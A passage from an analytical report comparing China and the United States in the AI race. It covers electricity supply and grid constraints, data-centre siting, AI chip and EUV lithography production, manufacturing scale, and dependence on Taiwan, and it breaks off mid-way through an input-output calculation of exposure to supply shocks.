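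Even if these shortages kept Nvidia's output at its 2026 level, Huawei's output of a million H100e in 2028 would still be only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, instead of 1 per cent.

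## China's electricity lead and the American power shortage

China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's total, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). American plants generated a record 4,430 TWh, according to *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026), a note from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. China's lead of 2.4 to 1 happens to equal the Allies' lead in combat aircraft in 1944. But electricity is much less specialised than a bomber, and data centres use less than 2 per cent of China's electricity.

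China's output is also growing faster. Its electricity consumption rose 5 per cent in 2025, to 10,368 TWh, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), while American generation rose 2.8 per cent. China added about 490 TWh of demand in a year, and the United States added about 120 TWh of generation.

### What the new plants can produce

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). American developers added 53 GW, their highest total since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). But the American total includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it, and the Chinese total must exclude them. Wind and solar made up about 440 GW of the Chinese total, according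 to industry figures in Ding, Sun and Yang (2026), *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*, and CREA and Global Energy Monitor count 78 GW of new coal plants. That leaves about 25 GW, less than the 66 GW of batteries China also installed. Excluding batteries, China added about 14 times as much capacity as the United States.

Most of the capacity China added in 2025 was wind and solar, which generate far less over a year than they would at full power. Wind and solar made up 47.3 per cent of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 per cent of the year's output, according to the State Council of China. They generated about 2,330 TWh from an average capacity of roughly 1,620 GW, equivalent to running at full power for 1,440 hours, or 16 per cent of the year. At the same rate, the 440 GW of wind and solar added in 2025 would generate about 630 TWh a year. The other 100 GW or so of new capacity, mostly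 coal, would generate about 410 TWh if it ran for 4,000 hours a year, as Chinese coal plants now do.

The same estimate for the United States needs two assumptions. If the 27 GW of new solar averages 24 per cent of its rated output, a typical American figure, it will produce 57 TWh a year. The remaining 11 GW, mainly wind and gas, would add 38 TWh at 40 per cent. The total of 95 TWh is plausible because American wind and solar output rose by 88 TWh in 2025, according to EIA's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (2026).

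| 2025 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated (TWh) | 10,600 | 4,430 | 2.4 |
| Capacity added, without batteries (GW) | 543 | 38 | 14 |
| Batteries added (GW) | 66 | 15 | 4.4 |
| Yearly output of the added capacity (TWh, estimate) | 1,040 | 95 | 11 |

So the fair figure for new supply is about 11 to 1. It measures what the new plants could produce, but China is not using all of that capacity, and many of the new plants are displacing output from older ones. Capacity reached 4.16 terawatts (TW) at the end of October 2026, up 10.9 per cent in a year, but the average plant ran for only 2,406 hours in those ten months, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that the average had already fallen by 312 hours in 2025.

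### Does China keep twice the power it needs?

A grid's reserve margin is the percentage by which the capacity available at peak demand exceeds that demand. American grids typically aim for at least 15 per cent, according to Insurance Journal (2026). David Fishman, a consultant on Chinese electricity, said in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) that China's margin had never fallen below 80 to 100 per cent. Commentators have widely repeated the figure as proof that China has solved the power problem.

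China's electricity demand peaked at a record 1.56 TW on 7 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's peak power load hits another summer record* (2026). Installed capacity was 4.08 TW at the end of July, a margin of about 160 per cent over peak demand. But this counts every solar panel at full output, and the panels produce nothing on a hot evening. Without wind and solar, China has about 2.1 TW of coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and other plants, and a margin of about 35 per cent. If 15 per cent of those plants were under repair or short of water, the margin would be about 15 per cent, the same as the American target.

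The China Electricity Council, the industry's association, forecast conditions much closer to this lower figure. It expected China to add more than 400 GW in 2026 but only about 100 GW of effective capacity, roughly equal to the growth in peak demand, according to Liao's *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (2026). It also expected tight supply in some south-western, central and eastern provinces during the summer. China had serious shortages as recently as 2021 and 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the country always having twice the capacity it needs. Fishman's range is defensible as a ratio based on nameplate capacity, but it is not comparable with the American 15 per cent.

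China has an enormous electricity surplus outside peak hours. Qin and Shearer (2026), in *Built for backup, contracted to run*, estimate that the country wasted 360 TWh of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, an average of 83 GW and about a quarter of what its wind and solar farms could have produced. The estimate is uncertain because it includes waste that grid companies do not report, but even a quarter of it would exceed the 2.6 to 4.5 GW that all of Huawei's 2026 chips would need.

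Coal plants could provide a steadier source of extra power. China had about 1,263 GW of them in June, running at an average of 46 per cent of capacity. Raising that by one percentage point would supply nearly 13 GW more around the clock. Qin and Shearer attribute the wasted wind and solar power partly to these plants, because they cannot easily switch off for a few hours and long-term contracts reserve a large share of sales for them. China therefore has plenty of energy for AI, but much of it is dirty, in the wrong province or available at the wrong hour.

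### Why an American data centre waits

American utilities had little practice at expanding when the AI boom began. Electricity demand rose by 1 per cent in total between 2005 and 2021, then by 8.7 per cent in the four years to 2025, according to pv magazine (2026). A developer that wants a large supply of power now faces several delays, some of them consecutive.

The developer first applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. The study has to cover failures as well as normal running, because a sudden loss of demand can destabilise a grid as badly as the loss of a power station. In July 2024 a voltage disturbance in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at once, cutting grid demand by 1,500 MW within seconds, according to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*.

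The queue for these studies is very long. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by Li, expects grid operators to serve about 28 per cent of the more than 1,000 GW that data-centre developers have requested. Even that would be about nine times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Many of the requests must be for projects that nobody will build, but the utility has to sort them from the real ones.

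If the study finds the network too weak, the utility must order equipment and upgrade the network. According to International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates cited by Yew and Wen, a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in an advanced economy, and waiting times for critical components have doubled in three years. Transformers, which change the voltage between the long-distance lines and the site, are among the scarcest components, and the United States imports many of them.

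Developers planned to open only 6.3 GW of gas plants in 2026. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) cites the limited supply of gas turbines as a main obstacle to building more. Uncertainty about demand is another. A gas plant lasts for decades, and a utility that builds one for a data centre that never opens must recover the cost from its other customers. Developers still seem committed to gas, since they cancelled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW of fossil plants they had planned at the start of 2025.

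Permits and local politics can stop a project at any of these stages. Li cites research that found local resistance blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars of data-centre projects in 2025, and a later count exceeded $130 billion. Data centres became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections, partly because voters blamed them for higher electricity bills. Federal policy has also slowed wind and solar projects, which developers can otherwise build fastest.

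China has such delays too. A large Chinese computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a substation takes three to five years from planning to completion, according to Zhao and colleagues. Fishman calls grid connection a non-issue for Chinese data centres. That may be true where local governments have built ahead of demand, but given these construction times, it probably isn't true everywhere.

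### Ways round the queue

Developers can avoid the queue by burning gas on site, as at Colossus 2. Amazon has been developing a much larger site at GW Ranch in Texas, with 7.65 GW of private gas generation planned and no grid connection, according to Li. That is more than all the gas capacity American developers planned to open in 2026, so its timetable depends on the same scarce turbines. In *So Much Solar*, Gearino (2026) counts only 2.7 GW of new fossil plants opened nationwide in the first half of the year.

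Batteries are arriving much faster. The United States had 43.6 GW of large batteries at the end of 2025, according to the EIA, and 55.7 GW nine months later, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). Operators added 18.2 GW in the 12 months to September. A battery can help a data centre connect sooner because the grid is usually short of power for only a few hours at a time. Suppose a site needs 1,000 MW, but for three hours on the hottest evenings the local line can supply only 800 MW. A battery can provide the other 200 MW for those hours and recharge overnight. It cannot replace a power station during a week of low wind or an all-day outage, and most of the new batteries serve the wider grid rather than a particular data centre.

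A data centre can also use less power when the grid is under strain, which costs less than opening late. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs a 100 MW site $178 million. If the same site opened on time but shut down completely for 0.5% of the year, or 44 hours, it would forgo about $12 million of income a year, or $144 million over twelve years. Most sites would need to reduce their load only partly.

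Training suits this arrangement because engineers can save a run and resume it later. Inference is harder to interrupt because its demand peaks in the daytime, when offices and shops also need power, but operators can move the work elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues describe a December 2025 trial in which State Grid's Shanghai branch and China Telecom shifted inference tasks on 104 AI processors from Shanghai to Fujian within three minutes. Users noticed no interruption, but the shift saved only 50 kilowatts, and a useful response to a summer peak would have to be thousands of times larger.

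### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts of an American power shortage became common in the winter of 2025–26. In January, Samantha Dart of Goldman Sachs said that almost all American grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). Two months earlier, the bank had forecast that China would have about 400 GW of spare capacity by the same year, three times the expected needs of all the world's data centres, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025). Elon Musk, whose company owns Colossus 2, predicted in January that, except in China, the industry would soon be "producing more chips than we can turn on", perhaps within the year.

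The table compares these and other forecasts with events up to early December 2026. The first row comes from EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), and the research firm BloombergNEF's forecasts come from Energy Connects.

| Date | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | US developers will add 64 GW in 2025 | They added 53 GW |
| November 2025 | China will have 400 GW spare by 2030 (Goldman Sachs) | Chinese plants are running fewer hours |
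| December 2025 | Some US markets could face effective shortfalls by 2030 (BloombergNEF) | Too early to judge |
| January 2026 | Almost all US grids will be short of spare capacity by 2030 (Goldman Sachs) | Too early to judge |
| January 2026 | More chips than the industry can switch on, perhaps in 2026 (Musk) | No clear sign so far |
| February 2026 | China will add 3,400 GW in five years (BloombergNEF) | About 410 GW in the year to October, 60% of the pace required |
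| February 2026 | US developers will add 86 GW in 2026 | 22 GW of solar, batteries and fossil plants by June |

American developers have overestimated how much they would build. They planned to open 43.4 GW of solar in 2026 but opened 11.5 GW in the first half, slightly less than in the same months of 2025. More plants usually open in the second half, but not enough did in 2025 to meet that year's plan. Forecasters have overestimated China too. BloombergNEF's forecast is more than twice the 1,500 GW that the Chinese government plans to add by 2030, and the recent pace is between the two.

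Musk's prediction is difficult to test because owners do not publish how many chips are waiting for power. American buyers kept ordering more chips through 2026, which would be odd if large numbers already sat idle. The largest idle stock in public reports, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, was waiting for permission from Beijing. Power shortages have delayed individual American sites, but there is little evidence that they have yet stopped the national stock of working chips from growing.

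The forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on how much electricity data centres will use, and analysts disagree about this. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central case, data centres use 11.8 per cent of American electricity by then, compared with almost 7 per cent in BloombergNEF's. The laboratory's case has their consumption growing by about 76 TWh a year, from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030. That growth would use 80 per cent of the output of new American plants built at the 2025 rate. In China, a government research academy expects computing to use 500 to 700 TWh by 2030, up from 196 TWh in 2025. That growth, of 60 to 100 TWh a year, would use 6 to 10 per cent of the output of new Chinese plants.

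### Putting the computers beside the power

China's wind, sun and coal are mostly in the north and west, far from its electricity users in the east. The government moves electricity to users over 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, which lose little power over long distances. One 2,260 km line can meet about a fifth of peak demand in the south-western city of Chongqing. Factories there cut output in earlier summers for lack of power, but in 2026 a local car-parts maker ran its production lines at full capacity, according to Xinhua's *How China's grid powers through peak summer demand* (2026).

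Since 2022 the government has also tried to move electricity demand by steering new data centres towards eight national hubs. The programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", requires them to get more than 80 per cent of their power from green sources. *The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026) puts the cost of building and running a centre in the west at 50 to 70 per cent of the cost in the east. In Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, the state company Datang opened a 500 MW solar farm for a cloud-computing park in May 2026 and plans 1.5 GW of wind. Zhao and colleagues report that the project should supply power at 0.36 yuan (about 5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, a fifth below the local average. But the IEA estimates that coal still supplies about 70 per cent of the electricity used by Chinese data centres.

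Inner Mongolia has attracted the largest data-centre plans. Wind and solar farms there and in four other electricity-exporting provinces waste an estimated 15 to 30 per cent of what they could generate, compared with less than 3 per cent in the large coastal provinces. Data centres built near these farms can use power that the long-distance lines can't carry. In August 2026 the cities of Hohhot and Ulanqab signed 13 computing projects worth $20.3 billion with firms including ByteDance and Cambricon, according to Li.

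DeepSeek's reported site at Ulanqab would be among the biggest. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about 1 GW that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The article relies on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has confirmed neither the site nor the chip order. If the gigawatt includes cooling, about 700 MW would reach the computers, enough for roughly 400,000 Ascend 950DTs at the power per chip projected for Horinger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 of those chips in 2026 for all its customers. A gigawatt is a modest amount of power for Inner Mongolia, but filling the site would take more than a year of Huawei's production of its best chips at the 2026 rate.

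Some western data centres have power but few customers. Zhao and colleagues found that some centres reach 80 per cent utilisation immediately, while others stay at 10 to 20 per cent for years. Local officials had reasons to build early, and a grid company that cannot see inside a private data centre has trouble predicting how heavily it will be used. Busy centres can strain a local grid even though China has surplus electricity. Computing made up 26 per cent of the electricity load in Datong, an old coal city, and used more power there in 2025 than the coal industry did.

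Distance causes other problems, of which slow responses are probably the least serious. An executive told Caixin that companies sometimes carry training data west on hard drives because sending it over the network could take months. Renting bandwidth can cost more than the cheap electricity saves. Zhao and colleagues add that inference for consumers can hardly be moved out of the east because users want instant answers, but this seems too strong for chatbots. The fibre link from Ulanqab to Beijing, 300 km away, adds 4.2 milliseconds, while the Huawei machines in the earlier tests took 15 to 50 milliseconds to produce each token. Even a centre much farther west would add little to the time a user waits for a paragraph.

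### Whether electricity decides

In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, Xie (2026), an economist in Shanghai, makes the boldest case for China. He expects AI models to become interchangeable, like steel or aluminium, and competition to push the price of AI services down to their cost. He takes electricity to be the largest part of that cost, so the country with the cheapest and most plentiful power would win. He puts the cost of Chinese solar power at about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour and recommends building data centres beside the solar farms, because delivering the power to the east can double its price.

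The argument is weakest on cost. Electricity makes up 7 per cent of the total in Epoch AI's cost model, so everything else would have to become more than 90 per cent cheaper before electricity reached half. Electricity is also a small expense with Chinese hardware. In ChinaTalk's 400 MW comparison, three years of Chinese electricity cost about a twelfth as much as the Huawei machines.

Xie would be closer to the truth if the world had more chips than work for them. An operator that has already paid for its chips will keep running them as long as customers cover the running costs, and electricity is a large share of those. In such a glut, prices could fall to running costs, and cheap power would be a real advantage. But Huawei is raising prices and Nvidia's customers are competing for supply, so the market in 2026 is far from a glut.

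Li's version relies more on the quantity of electricity than on its price, arguing that America has too little to use all its chips. Several Americans broadly agree. OpenAI has warned the government that an "electron gap" threatens the country's lead, and Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution says the availability of power, not chips, now determines how fast American developers can move. The delays OpenAI complains of are real, though it has an obvious interest in faster permits.

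A shortage of chips limits AI in China, so more electricity does not help. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, gives the usual American reply, that China has abundant energy while the United States is ahead in chips and models. Both sides of this argument can be right, because chips can be the main constraint in China while electricity is the main constraint in the United States.

Dividing the new electricity supply by the average draw of a chip gives a rough estimate of how many chips it would take for power to become the limit. With the average load (71 per cent) and overheads (14 per cent) in Epoch AI's cost model, each H100e draws 0.69 kW at Colossus 2, and 1.7 to 2.9 kW with Huawei's chips at Horinger. In the table, Chinese AI gets only a tenth of the output of the plants that China added in 2025, while American AI gets all the output of the plants that the United States added.

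| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average output of plants added in 2025 (GW) | 119 | 11 |
| Share assumed for AI | one tenth | all |
| Average power per H100e (kW) | 1.7–2.9 | 0.69 |
| Chips this could run (million H100e a year) | 4–7 | 16 |
| Chips arriving in 2026 (million H100e) | 1.1 | 17 |

The Chinese figure for 2026 covers the output of all domestic chipmakers. Their production would have to grow about fourfold before the chips used even a tenth of the electricity supply China adds in a year. The American figure covers 72 per cent of Nvidia's output and excludes Google's chips. Those chips already need more power than a year's new American plants could supply, even if no other customer used any of it.

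The United States can still power new AI chips because its existing plants could run for more hours. Their average output in 2025 was about 506 GW, less than half of installed capacity, and better chips need less electricity for the same work. Above the limit of 16 million H100e a year, new data centres therefore begin to depend on existing plants running for more hours and on the methods for getting through peak hours. If developers completed all 86 GW in the 2026 plan, the limit would rise to about 26 million. Nvidia would pass that limit in 2027 if its output doubled and the United States kept its usual share of the chips, unless the new chips were at least 30 per cent more efficient.

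China is unlikely to make enough AI chips to reach its electricity limit this decade unless it gets much more memory. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028. Epoch AI's speculative figure for 2030 is far higher, at 12 to 18 million, but at the efficiency of today's Huawei chips even that many would draw 20 to 52 GW, between a sixth and a little under half of what the generating capacity China added in 2025 can supply.

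## Manufacturing scale and dependence on foreign suppliers

China accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing by value added and the United States for about 17 per cent, according to World Bank figures. The United States held roughly China's current share in 1938, by the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimate, and within six years it was by far the largest producer of munitions. If converted civilian plants could make AI hardware, as Ford's made bombers, China would be better placed than the United States to mass-produce it. Chinese industry can make most of what goes into a data centre, but it has much more trouble making the chips, and the most trouble making the lithography machines that print them.

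### What converts and what does not

Apart from its processors and memory, an AI server consists of circuit boards, power supplies, pumps and sheet metal, and Chinese electronics firms already make similar products by the million. Chinese companies such as Zhongji Innolight are also among the main suppliers of optical transceivers to American data centres, which helps explain why Huawei could design a machine that needs 6,912 of them.

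| Input | Nearest civilian industry | Chinese supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Construction, air conditioning | Ample |
| Transformers and batteries | Grid equipment, electric cars | Ample |
| Servers and optical links | Phones, computers, telecoms | Ample, apart from the AI chips |
| Older-generation chips | Cars, appliances | Growing fast |
| Large AI dies | Phone chips | Limited by low yields |
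| High-bandwidth memory | Ordinary memory | Barely begun |
| EUV machines | None | Prototypes only |

China's strong construction and electrical equipment industries can easily supply data centres, but this lowers only a fairly small part of the cost because most of the money goes on IT equipment.

In its chapter *Chained to China* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, expects China's output of older-generation chips to surge soon. The commission fears that overcapacity could drive other producers out of business and leave the world dependent on China for parts that most electronic devices need. Data centres also need these chips to regulate power and control equipment, though other chips do the AI computation.

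Older fabs can still help a chipmaker produce more advanced chips, because 28 nm and 7 nm lines both need clean rooms, trained staff and immersion lithography machines, which shine deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through water to sharpen the pattern. With multipatterning, the chipmaker can move these machines to finer work. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, put China about five years behind the leaders in high-volume production of leading-edge logic, with its main gains in chip design and older chips.

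This route becomes harder as chips get larger and their features get smaller. The research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and confirmed that SMIC had made it on its N+3 process. But in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), the firm expects yields on the much larger data-centre chips to be too low for the process to be viable.

### Why EUV machines take so long

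An EUV machine usually makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of it, so after ten mirrors 2.8 per cent remains (0.7¹⁰). If each mirror reflected 65 per cent, 1.3 per cent would remain, less than half as much. Small defects in the mirrors therefore cause a large loss of light. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that only the German firm Zeiss can make mirrors that are precise enough.

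No civilian plant makes anything close enough to an EUV lithography machine to be converted to producing them. ASML took 18 years to go from its first demonstration machine in 2001 to commercial machines in 2019, according to the Dutch technology site IO+, whereas many American wartime weapons reached full production in two or three. Experience in lithography did not guarantee success either. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) notes that Nikon and Canon, which had long dominated the business, never mastered EUV.

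China has a prototype EUV lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers, including former ASML employees, had finished it early that year using parts from older ASML machines. According to TrendForce's (2025) summary of the report, the machine generated EUV light but had not made working chips, and the government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Huawei's Yu Chengdong confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography.

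In the same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a separate EUV light source and claimed that 90 per cent of its parts are Chinese. The source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, compared with about 600 watts from ASML's production sources.

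Power matters because each wafer needs a fixed dose of light. With the same optics, a source with a tenth of the power takes ten times as long to expose a wafer. The figures in the last column below are based on an assumed rate of 200 wafers an hour for a 600-watt machine and exclude loading time.

| Light source | Power (watts) | Wafers exposed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 600 | 200 |
| Harbin | 100 | 33 |
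| Langdao Silex | 15 | 5 |

The Chinese state might buy a machine that exposes 33 wafers an hour, even though no commercial chipmaker would. Huawei's Ascend 950s for 2026 need about 3,600 wafers a month on the earlier figures. If each wafer needed 15 EUV exposures, that would be 54,000 exposures a month. A machine running for 500 hours a month at Harbin's power could do 16,500, so four machines would be enough. At 15 watts, it would take 22. Machines used only for China's AI chips therefore don't have to be commercially viable. The 500 hours is the weak point in this calculation, because Li names long-term stability, along with power, as a major unsolved problem.

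Outside experts are sceptical of the Chinese timetable. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports doubts that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-backed projects have to show results to attract more money. According to Tom's Hardware, no primary source has confirmed rumours that Huawei would start trial production with EUV in 2025. A few working chips seem possible around 2030, but volume production that early seems unlikely.

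China's progress with the older DUV machines gives some idea of how far a prototype is from large-scale production. China began making its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Tom's Hardware puts Chinese production at five machines a year and ASML's at 130. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the flagship Chinese machine contains Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML. Chinese toolmakers are stronger in etching and thin-film deposition, the other main steps in making a chip.

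### What state money can buy

China's central government subsidizes chips mainly through a national investment fund known as the Big Fund. The fund's third phase began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials were considering a further $28 billion to $70 billion in incentives. The five-year plan Beijing adopted in 2026 prioritizes self-reliance in semiconductors and computing power, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). No reliable total exists for chip subsidies in 2026, partly because provincial grants, cheap loans and tax relief come on top of the national money.

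These sums are large but not exceptional for the industry. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that it would spend $52 billion to $56 billion on plant and equipment that year. That is more than the whole third phase of the Big Fund, which has several years to invest its money. J.P. Morgan estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025.

Requiring chipmakers to buy domestic equipment may help Chinese toolmakers more than funding does. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Huawei is similarly funding lithography firms and pressing SMIC to use their tools, according to Stanciuc. Toolmakers need fabs to run their machines all day to learn which parts fail, and most of that work used to go to foreign equipment. In the meantime, fabs that have to use less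 reliable tools will waste more wafers.

### Robots and drones

Manufacturing scale matters more directly for the machines that AI would operate. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 per cent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. American factories installed about 34,000. Most of these robots weld, lift or paint according to fixed programs and need little AI, but making them has created a supply industry for motors, gears and sensors.

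Humanoid robots use the same suppliers, as well as those of the electric-car industry. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, and two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made roughly 70 per cent of them. Electric cars and robots both need batteries, motors and cameras, so switching from electric cars to robots resembles the conversion of car plants to bombers more closely than anything in chipmaking does.

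The largest figures are for drones. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that the army bought about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. He said that Russia and Ukraine each made about 4 million a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. His figure for China is a guess about capacity, not a count of output, but 8 million a year would be 160 times what the army was buying. Armies also use up drones, so drones, unlike data-centre chips, meet the first condition for a war of production, which is attrition.

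Producing more robot bodies does not automatically produce more useful robots. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told the World Robot Conference in August that the industry was approaching its "ChatGPT moment", but that explosive growth still depended on breakthroughs in software. Those breakthroughs might come from models trained on scarce data-centre chips. A smaller version of such a model can then run on a chip inside the robot, where a 7 nm or older processor may be good enough. In that case, China's weakness in leading-edge chips would slow the development of robot software more than the production of robots.

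### The American lead and where it is made

In 1944 American factories produced 61 per cent of the munitions of the three main Allies. The United States has no comparable share in making AI chips, and much of the industrial mass it relies on is in allied countries. American firms design most of these chips, but TSMC fabricates and packages nearly all the leading ones in Taiwan, ASML builds the EUV machines in the Netherlands, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea supplied about four fifths of the high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

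*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a strategy as well as a weakness. The firm argues that only a coalition can match China's combination of a protected home market and vast production capacity, because demand from one country is too small for allied firms to invest on the same scale.

The coalition's supply of chipmaking equipment and materials is less secure than the nationality of its suppliers suggests. American chipmakers buy about $27 billion of equipment and materials a year, 95 per cent of it from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan. Those companies make only 68 per cent of the total in the same places, according to a trade-association report described in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). The difference is worth about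 $7 billion a year. More than 5 per cent of the total originates in China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

The United States depends on Taiwan for AI hardware far more than on any other foreign supplier. Taiwan had 92 per cent of world capacity for the most complex logic chips, according to figures cited by ITIF (2025), while the United States had none in 2022. In January 2026, 94 per cent of American GPU imports came from Taiwan, according to Chmura, an economics consultancy. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* covers a wider group of AI-related goods. Taiwan's share of the combined shipments of these goods to the United States from Taiwan, Mexico, Vietnam and China rose from 37 per cent in early 2022 to 66 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. These figures understate the dependence because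 servers assembled in Mexico contain chips from Taiwan.

TSMC's fabs in Arizona are the main attempt to reduce US dependence on chips made abroad. The first began volume production in late 2024 on a 4 nm-class process, and in October 2025 it produced the first American-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TSMC plans 3 nm production at a second fab in 2027 and more advanced processes at a third by the end of the decade. In March 2025 it raised its planned investment to $165 billion, to cover six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. TSMC does not publish the first fab's output, but it originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month.

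A fab of the size TSMC first planned for Arizona, about 20,000 wafers a month, could in principle make all of Nvidia's AI dies. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips for 2026 contain about 11.8 million large logic dies, at two per chip. If 60 dies fit on a wafer and 80 per cent of them are usable, Nvidia needs some 20,000 wafers a month. In practice, the Arizona fab also serves Apple and others, and it cannot make the Rubin chips, which need a 3 nm process. Finished wafers also have to cross the Pacific to be packaged into working chips until the Arizona packaging plants open, probably around 2028.

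Forecasts of the American share of chipmaking depend on which chips are counted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, projected that the United States would have almost 30 per cent of world capacity for chips below 10 nm by 2032 and China only 2 per cent, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A New York Times report, summarised by Finviz, gives an American share of only about 10 per cent of the whole chip market despite $200 billion of planned investment by 2030. The first forecast is the relevant one for AI, but its figure for China already looks too low. SMIC alone may reach 80,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better in 2027. That would be 2 per cent of the total only if world capacity were 4 million such wafers a month, and TSMC's entire capacity, including older processes, is about 1.4 million.

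### What a blockade or war would remove

A blockade of Taiwan would stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips within weeks. Bloomberg Economics estimated that output of advanced electronics would fall by 60 per cent in a blockade and 85 per cent in a war, according to The Columbian (2024). In 2026 it estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in the first year, Insurance Journal reported. South Korea would lose 23 per cent of its GDP, so its production of high-bandwidth memory would probably fall too.

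A working paper from the US International Trade Commission, cited by ITIF, found that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 per cent. This average can understate the damage because it covers many kinds of chip, some of which have other suppliers. Buyers of Nvidia's latest processors would have no other supplier.

The existing data centres would keep running, however, which would preserve the American lead for some time. If the world's stock reaches 50 million H100e by the end of 2026 and the United States has 76 per cent of it, the American stock will be about 38 million. China might have 5 million. All Chinese chipmakers together produce about 1.1 million a year, and would need 30 years to make up the difference at that rate. At the 12 to 18 million a year that Epoch AI imagines for Huawei in 2030, it would take two or three years. Chinese production would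 also suffer, because SMIC and CXMT still use foreign equipment and materials.

In a long supply interruption, how long existing chips last would also matter, and the Arizona fabs would become far more valuable if their supplies of memory and packaging held out.

In an exercise run by the RAND research institute simulating a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan, officials and executives generally found no good short-term options for dealing with the loss of Taiwan's chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* argues that the country best able to withstand such a loss has the upper hand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Washington should use American dependence on Taiwan to make the case for the island's stability, both to Beijing and at home.

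### Which economy is more exposed

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey, who wrote the study, traced chips through input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He modelled a Taiwan supply shock and a decoupling of the two economies.

The advantage of such tables is that they capture indirect purchases. Suppose chips make up 1 per cent of a carmaker's costs, and electronic modules another 10 per cent. If chips are 20 per cent of the cost of a module, the carmaker's total dependence on chips is 1 + (10 × 0.2), or 3 per cent, three times what its own invoices show. For a whole economy the calculation uses a matrix, A, in which each entry gives the value of one industry's product that another needs per dollar of output. Adding the direct purchases, the suppliers'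 purchases, their suppliers' purchases and so on gives:

total requirements = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

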